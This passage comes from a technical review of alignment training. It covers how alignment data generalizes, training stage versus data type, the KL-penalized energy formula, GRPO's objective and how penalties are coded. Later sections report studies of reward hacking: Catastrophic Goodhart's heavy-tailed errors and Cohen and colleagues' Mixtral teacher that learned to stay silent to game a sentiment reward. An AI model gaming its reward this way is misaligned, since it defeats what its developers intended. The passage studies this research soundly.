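In December 2026, Lindsey, from another team at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that training on close copies of a test lowered the rate on that test but not on separate audits. Some of the data they tried generalized much further,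 but that doesn't mean most alignment data do.

### Whether the stage or the kind of data matters

Most of the experiments changed both the training stage and the kind of data at once. Several of these results could therefore mean that a model learns values more deeply during pretraining, or only that it learns them better from documents than from sample conversations.

The main evidence that the training stage matters comes from the warning tags. When Maini and colleagues used tags in pretraining, about 8 per cent of replies were harmful after the mathematics training, compared with about 30 per cent when they used tags only in instruction tuning. But the model also saw far more tagged text in pretraining, which may explain some of the difference. The results of Tice and colleagues suggest that the stage matters less. With good examples added at the end of pretraining, the model made misaligned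 choices 15.2 per cent of the time after post-training. This was close to the 13.2 per cent for good examples throughout, and it took less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

The evidence that the kind of data matters is stronger. Kutasov and colleagues converted their documents about the constitution into questions and answers and trained separate models on each version. The documents taught facts about the constitution better, but the models differed only slightly on open-ended questions about values. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that a model has learned most of its facts from documents and may learn from unfamiliar claims in chat answers that the assistant makes things up. But the advice data was also chat, and its effects carried over to tests very different from the training data, so the document format can't be essential. The successful datasets all give reasons for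 good behavior or describe a whole character, instead of only showing the right action.

Even among documents, the content makes a large difference. Tice and colleagues found that adding a kind AI companion to classic novels helped their models much less than documents about AIs in high-stakes dilemmas did. Anthropic's stories worked better, perhaps because they followed the constitution and explained the characters' reasons, or because the models were more capable.

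The order of training may also matter. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values after pretraining and before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had been trained on different documents. Examples of good behavior usually fit more than one set of values, and the documents may have determined which set the model learned from the examples. If so, the documents would be useful before fine-tuning even if they had little effect after it.

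To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same documents, with the same token count and learning rate, some before chat training and some after it. They would then train every copy against the values in the documents. If all the copies lost those values equally fast, the stage at which they were trained on the documents would matter little. If the copies trained on the documents before chat training kept the values longer, that would be a reason to start alignment before post-training, independent of what the documents contain.

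## Where actual training departs from the energy formula

The energy formula describes the optimal model for a given reward and penalty, treating each prompt separately. Real training runs for a limited time and uses the same weights for many prompts, so even a correct formula can describe the resulting model badly.

### How far training gets

The derivation of the optimum p\* also shows that a model's objective J falls short of the best possible value by β times the model's KL divergence from p\*. In the poem example, with β = 0.5, the unchanged reference model has J = 0.15 and the optimum has J = 0.46, so the reference model's divergence from the optimum is about 0.6 nats. Developers can easily record a model's average reward and its divergence from the reference model during training, but they also need Z to calculate its divergence from the optimum.

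For pass-or-fail rewards, Z depends only on β and how often the reference model succeeds. If the reference model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time and β = 0.1, the optimal model would solve it 99.96 per cent of the time. A trained model that solves it only 70 per cent of the time is then at least 1.7 nats from the optimum. Under the Bayesian reading that Korbak and colleagues proposed, training only approximates the posterior, so such a gap does not count against the formula.

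Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, offer a stronger defense. They show that under an idealized form of training, a model that stops early is itself a reweighting of the reference model. After training for a time *t*, its probabilities are

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(s · r(y)), with s = (1 − exp(−βt))/β.

The strength *s* starts at zero and approaches the formula's 1/β. With β = 0.1, *s* is 0.95 at t = 1 and 6.3 at t = 10, and its limit is 10. If β is zero, *s* equals *t*. Stopping an unpenalized run at t = 10 therefore gives the same model as training to convergence with β = 0.1, so early stopping can have the same effect as a KL penalty.

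This defense assumes natural-gradient training, which measures the size of a step by how much the output probabilities change. In ordinary gradient ascent, if each response has its own adjustable score, a step changes that score in proportion to the response's current probability. For the model that solves a problem by algebra 9.9 per cent of the time and by geometry 0.1 per cent of the time, the first step raises the score of algebra 99 times as much as that of geometry. The ratio of their probabilities therefore grows, although both earn the same reward and the formula keeps the ratio fixed. Training could restore the old ratio only with a KL penalty and enough time.

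### What current recipes do with the penalty

GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, has a KL penalty but generally aims at a different optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, trace the difference to two features. GRPO rescales each reward by subtracting the average of a group of sampled responses and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Its penalty also pushes the weights as if it measured KL(p₀‖p), the divergence of the reference model from the trained one, when the formula uses KL(p‖p₀). For large groups, their conditions imply that training settles where

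p(y) = p₀(y) / (1 − A(y)/β),

with *A(y)* standing for the rescaled reward. This analysis leaves out GRPO's limit on the size of each update.

Suppose the reference model gives the right answer 0.1 per cent of the time and β is 0.04, the default that Vojnovic and Yun cite for a Hugging Face training library. After training, about one answer in 70 million would be wrong under the energy formula, compared with 0.16 per cent under the GRPO version. Responses with equal rewards would still keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, which is an important part of the energy view. Changing both GRPO's rescaling and its penalty restores the original formula.

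The penalty's effect also depends on how it is coded. Subtracting β times the log-ratio ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) from each reward gives the intended penalty on average. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that adding the same term to the training loss instead has no effect on average. A model can raise the probability of some responses only by lowering that of others, so the gradients of the log-probabilities cancel when averaged over its own samples. GRPO's usual penalty avoids this problem but still gives a biased gradient. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, the penalty therefore barely restrains the model even at a reasonable β, and the guide recommends putting it in the reward. The β reported for a training run thus doesn't determine which optimum the training was moving the model toward.

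Other recipes drop the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, cites two 2025 papers for the view that it is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. With pass-or-fail rewards and no penalty, every model that is always right scores equally well, whether it repeats one correct answer or uses a thousand. The outcome therefore depends on the starting weights and the course of training.

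The path training takes can affect the result even with a penalty. In theory, resetting the penalty's reference to the latest model each round is equivalent to keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty's weight, β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two methods and found that resets worked better. The proposed explanation is that resets keep the model near responses that the reward model scores reliably, while weakening the penalty towards the original model does not.

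### When prompts share weights

Under the energy formula, rewarding frank replies to a poem changes the energies of replies to that poem and nothing else. A model with shared weights can behave quite differently. Suppose a model gives frank replies 20 per cent of the time to both a poem and a business plan, and that its log-odds of frankness are

- poem: u₁ + c₁w
- business plan: u₂ + c₂w.

The weights u₁ and u₂ each affect one prompt. The weight *w* starts at zero and affects both, with strengths set by the constants c₁ and c₂. Gradient ascent on the poem alone changes *w* c₁ times as much as it changes u₁. The table shows the result once the poem's log-odds have risen by 4.

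| Constants | Frank about the poem | Frank about the business plan |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ = c₂ = 0 (nothing shared) | 93% | 20% |
| c₁ = c₂ = 1 | 93% | 65% |
| c₁ = c₂ = 3 | 93% | 90% |
| c₁ = 1, c₂ = −1 | 93% | 3% |

All four models start with the same probabilities for both prompts and receive the same training, yet frankness spreads almost completely in one model and nearly disappears in another. Their output energies before training are identical, so these energies could not have predicted the difference.

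A defender can reply that the formula applies to whatever prompts the penalty covers. If training includes business plans, with a KL penalty but no reward, the optimum is 93 per cent frankness for the poem and 20 per cent for the plan. In the second model, training can reach this by lowering u₂ to cancel the change in *w*. A penalty on other subjects also kept the narrow medical models from becoming broadly misaligned. But developers can't list every prompt that users will type, and a model may not be flexible enough to treat them all separately. If *w* were the only adjustable weight in the second model, the best result would be 65 per cent frankness on both prompts.

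Tan and Hong's idealized training excludes this problem by assuming that each prompt's probabilities evolve independently, as in the first row. Li and Liu distinguish how an algorithm moves through the weights from how the model's behavior has changed by the end. They accept that the path through the weights can strongly affect practical results, but they use the energy view only for the change in behavior.

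Limited weights can also distort the answers to a single prompt. Dymetman shows this with a model that writes three tokens from an alphabet of 0, 1 and 2, and gets a reward if the first and last match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The trained model chooses its third token based only on the second, without access to the first. As β approaches zero, the formula's optimum keeps the reference model's proportions among all nine passing sequences, but the best model that training could find did not.

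| β | Most common sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |

Repeating one token is the easiest way for this model to pass reliably. At low β, a small gain in the pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety, so training drops six passing sequences that together hold about 49 per cent of the optimum's probability. With other weights, the same model would match the optimum's proportions much more closely but pass less often. In the narrowing that GX-Chen and colleagues described, by contrast, the optimum itself was narrow. Dymetman presents this collapse as a likely tendency, not a theorem about large models, and a transformer can use more than one earlier token. But gradient ascent also collapsed at low β when the model could use both earlier tokens and so could represent the optimum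 exactly.

### Small divergences and large changes

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into a response's true usefulness and an error, and shows that a KL penalty meant to limit the damage from a wrong reward can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential. A model can then earn an enormous average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while being no more useful than the reference model.

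For example, suppose that in the reference model an error above *t* has a probability of 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, or exp(−t), which is not. Raising this probability to 10/t adds about 10 or more to the average reward in both cases. The last two columns give the KL divergence that results from this change.

| Size of error, *t* | New probability | Cost if heavy-tailed | Cost if light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
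| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, training can make the model's errors rarer and more extreme until the KL penalty almost vanishes. The derivation of the energy formula also fails, because it needs a finite Z, and an unbounded heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite at every β. A real model has finitely many possible responses, so its Z is finite, but a few extreme responses could still account for most of it.

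Kwa and colleagues also prove that if usefulness and error are both light-tailed and independent, and usefulness has no upper limit, lowering β raises the optimal model's usefulness without limit. This result requires independence, because if large errors occur only in mediocre responses, those responses can score highest even when the errors are light-tailed.

Their tests of two open reward models mostly suggested light tails. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but using the best one in 1 per cent of responses would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails. Pass-or-fail rewards are bounded and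 avoid the failure that heavy tails cause, but limiting a reward can cause other errors. For instance, a trading model with capped rewards gets the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find the low-divergence failure, which is only one of many ways to score well. They suspect that real errors are not independent of usefulness, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

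*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that remains even when training follows the formula exactly. Developers want a model that stays close to what a trusted person would do, but the reference model is only a learned imitation of people. Suppose the person never takes some harmful action, but the reference model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A trained model that copies the reference model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

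In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator of a person can't rule out everything that person would never do. If it gives more weight to simple explanations, it should be especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior. Reinforcement learning can then find and amplify this behavior. Suppose the imitator gives a weight of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that, after some unprecedented event, the person would always do X. After that event, a model can switch to X permanently with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, whether it takes ten actions or ten thousand. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

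They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The trained model played a teacher and earned reward when a student, played by the base model, replied in a positive tone. With a KL limit of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave an empty reply, which the sentiment model scored as neutral. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, and continuing to say nothing added little. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's conversations better than the trained model's in 85 per cent of comparisons at 10 nats and 89 per cent at 20.

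Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in the training data has a teacher who behaves like this, so the model probably moved further from how people behave than from the model trained to imitate them. But the budgets were large. Ten nats are about enough to raise the probability of a behavior from one in 100,000 to 90 per cent, so a visible change isn't surprising. The experiment also doesn't test the claim that the highest-scoring behavior is simple, and the behavior it produced, a silent teacher, is far from catastrophic.

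They still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, because when the KL divergence is finite, anything the reference model gives zero probability also has zero probability after training. They propose replacing the reference model with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If the true hypothesis is among them, a model that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay close to the person. Nobody knew how to build a practical version when they proposed it.

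### What a barrier between outputs would be

In physics, a barrier is a region of high energy that a system must pass through to get from one state to another. Whether one exists depends on the possible moves as well as the energies. Suppose three states in a row have energies of 0, 5 and 0. A system that can move only between neighbors has to pass through the middle state, which is about 150 times less likely than either end, but if it can jump directly from one end to the other, there is no barrier. A language model normally writes each response from scratch instead of moving to it from another response, so the energies of whole responses alone don't establish a barrier between them.

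Tan and Hong supply them by studying a model that repeatedly turns one state into another, as when it revises its own draft. Let *T(g | f)* be the probability that it turns draft *f* into draft *g*. They prove that, under two assumptions, each draft has a potential *V* such that

ln[T(g | f) / T(f | g)] = V(f) − V(g).

This condition is called detailed balance. If *V* is 2 lower for the polished draft than for the rough one, the model is *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely to turn the rough draft into the polished one as the reverse. Detailed balance also makes the model equally likely to go around a loop of drafts in either direction. A barrier can then be clearly defined as a lack of likely revisions between two groups of drafts, so that the model takes a long time to get from one group to the other.

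The first assumption is that the reward for a revision equals the quality of the new draft minus the quality of the old one. The old draft's quality is the same for every possible revision, so it doesn't affect the optimal model, and the reward must in effect depend only on the new draft. This may suit polishing an essay, but it doesn't suit answering ordinary questions, because a good answer to one is usually a bad answer to another.

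The second assumption is a symmetry in pretraining. The base model's probability of going from *f* to *g*, divided by its probability of going back, must equal the frequency of *g* divided by the frequency of *f* in the data as a whole. This holds if *f* followed by *g* is as common in the data as *g* followed by *f*. But text often has a direction. For example, answers follow questions far more often than they precede them. Tan and Hong expect the symmetry to hold only approximately, and only when states are broad categories such as topics or meanings. Their theorem also assumes that training has reached the KL-penalized optimum.

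*Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence of detailed balance in practice. The researchers gave GPT-5 Nano a word whose letters add up to 100, with A as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another such word. In 20,000 attempts, it produced 645 different valid words. For 140 loops of three words, the probability of going around in one direction matched the probability of going around in the other, within measurement error.

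In a second task, where several models revised mathematical formulas, a potential fitted to the transitions matched the measured log-ratios with a correlation of 0.92. This correlation is partly due to the fitting, which estimated a separate value for each of thousands of formulas from the same data. The loop test doesn't have this problem, but it can include only loops whose every step occurred in both directions, so it leaves out strongly one-way loops. In both tasks, the models also turn an object into another of the same kind, which makes symmetry more likely than it would be in conversation.

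Learning doesn't always produce detailed balance. *Emergence of Nonequilibrium Latent Cycles in Unsupervised Generative Modeling* (2025) trained models that could learn either balanced or unbalanced transitions, though they weren't language models. They always learned unbalanced transitions, and the models with clearer cycles reproduced the data more faithfully.

Li and Liu can use "basin" and "barrier" without detailed balance. They call the terms shorthand for the shape of a distribution and for what a model can reach on a finite budget, and they don't treat every sudden improvement as a phase transition. This defense works for their barriers, which are unlikely steps in producing a single response, because writing the response moves the model from one step to the next.
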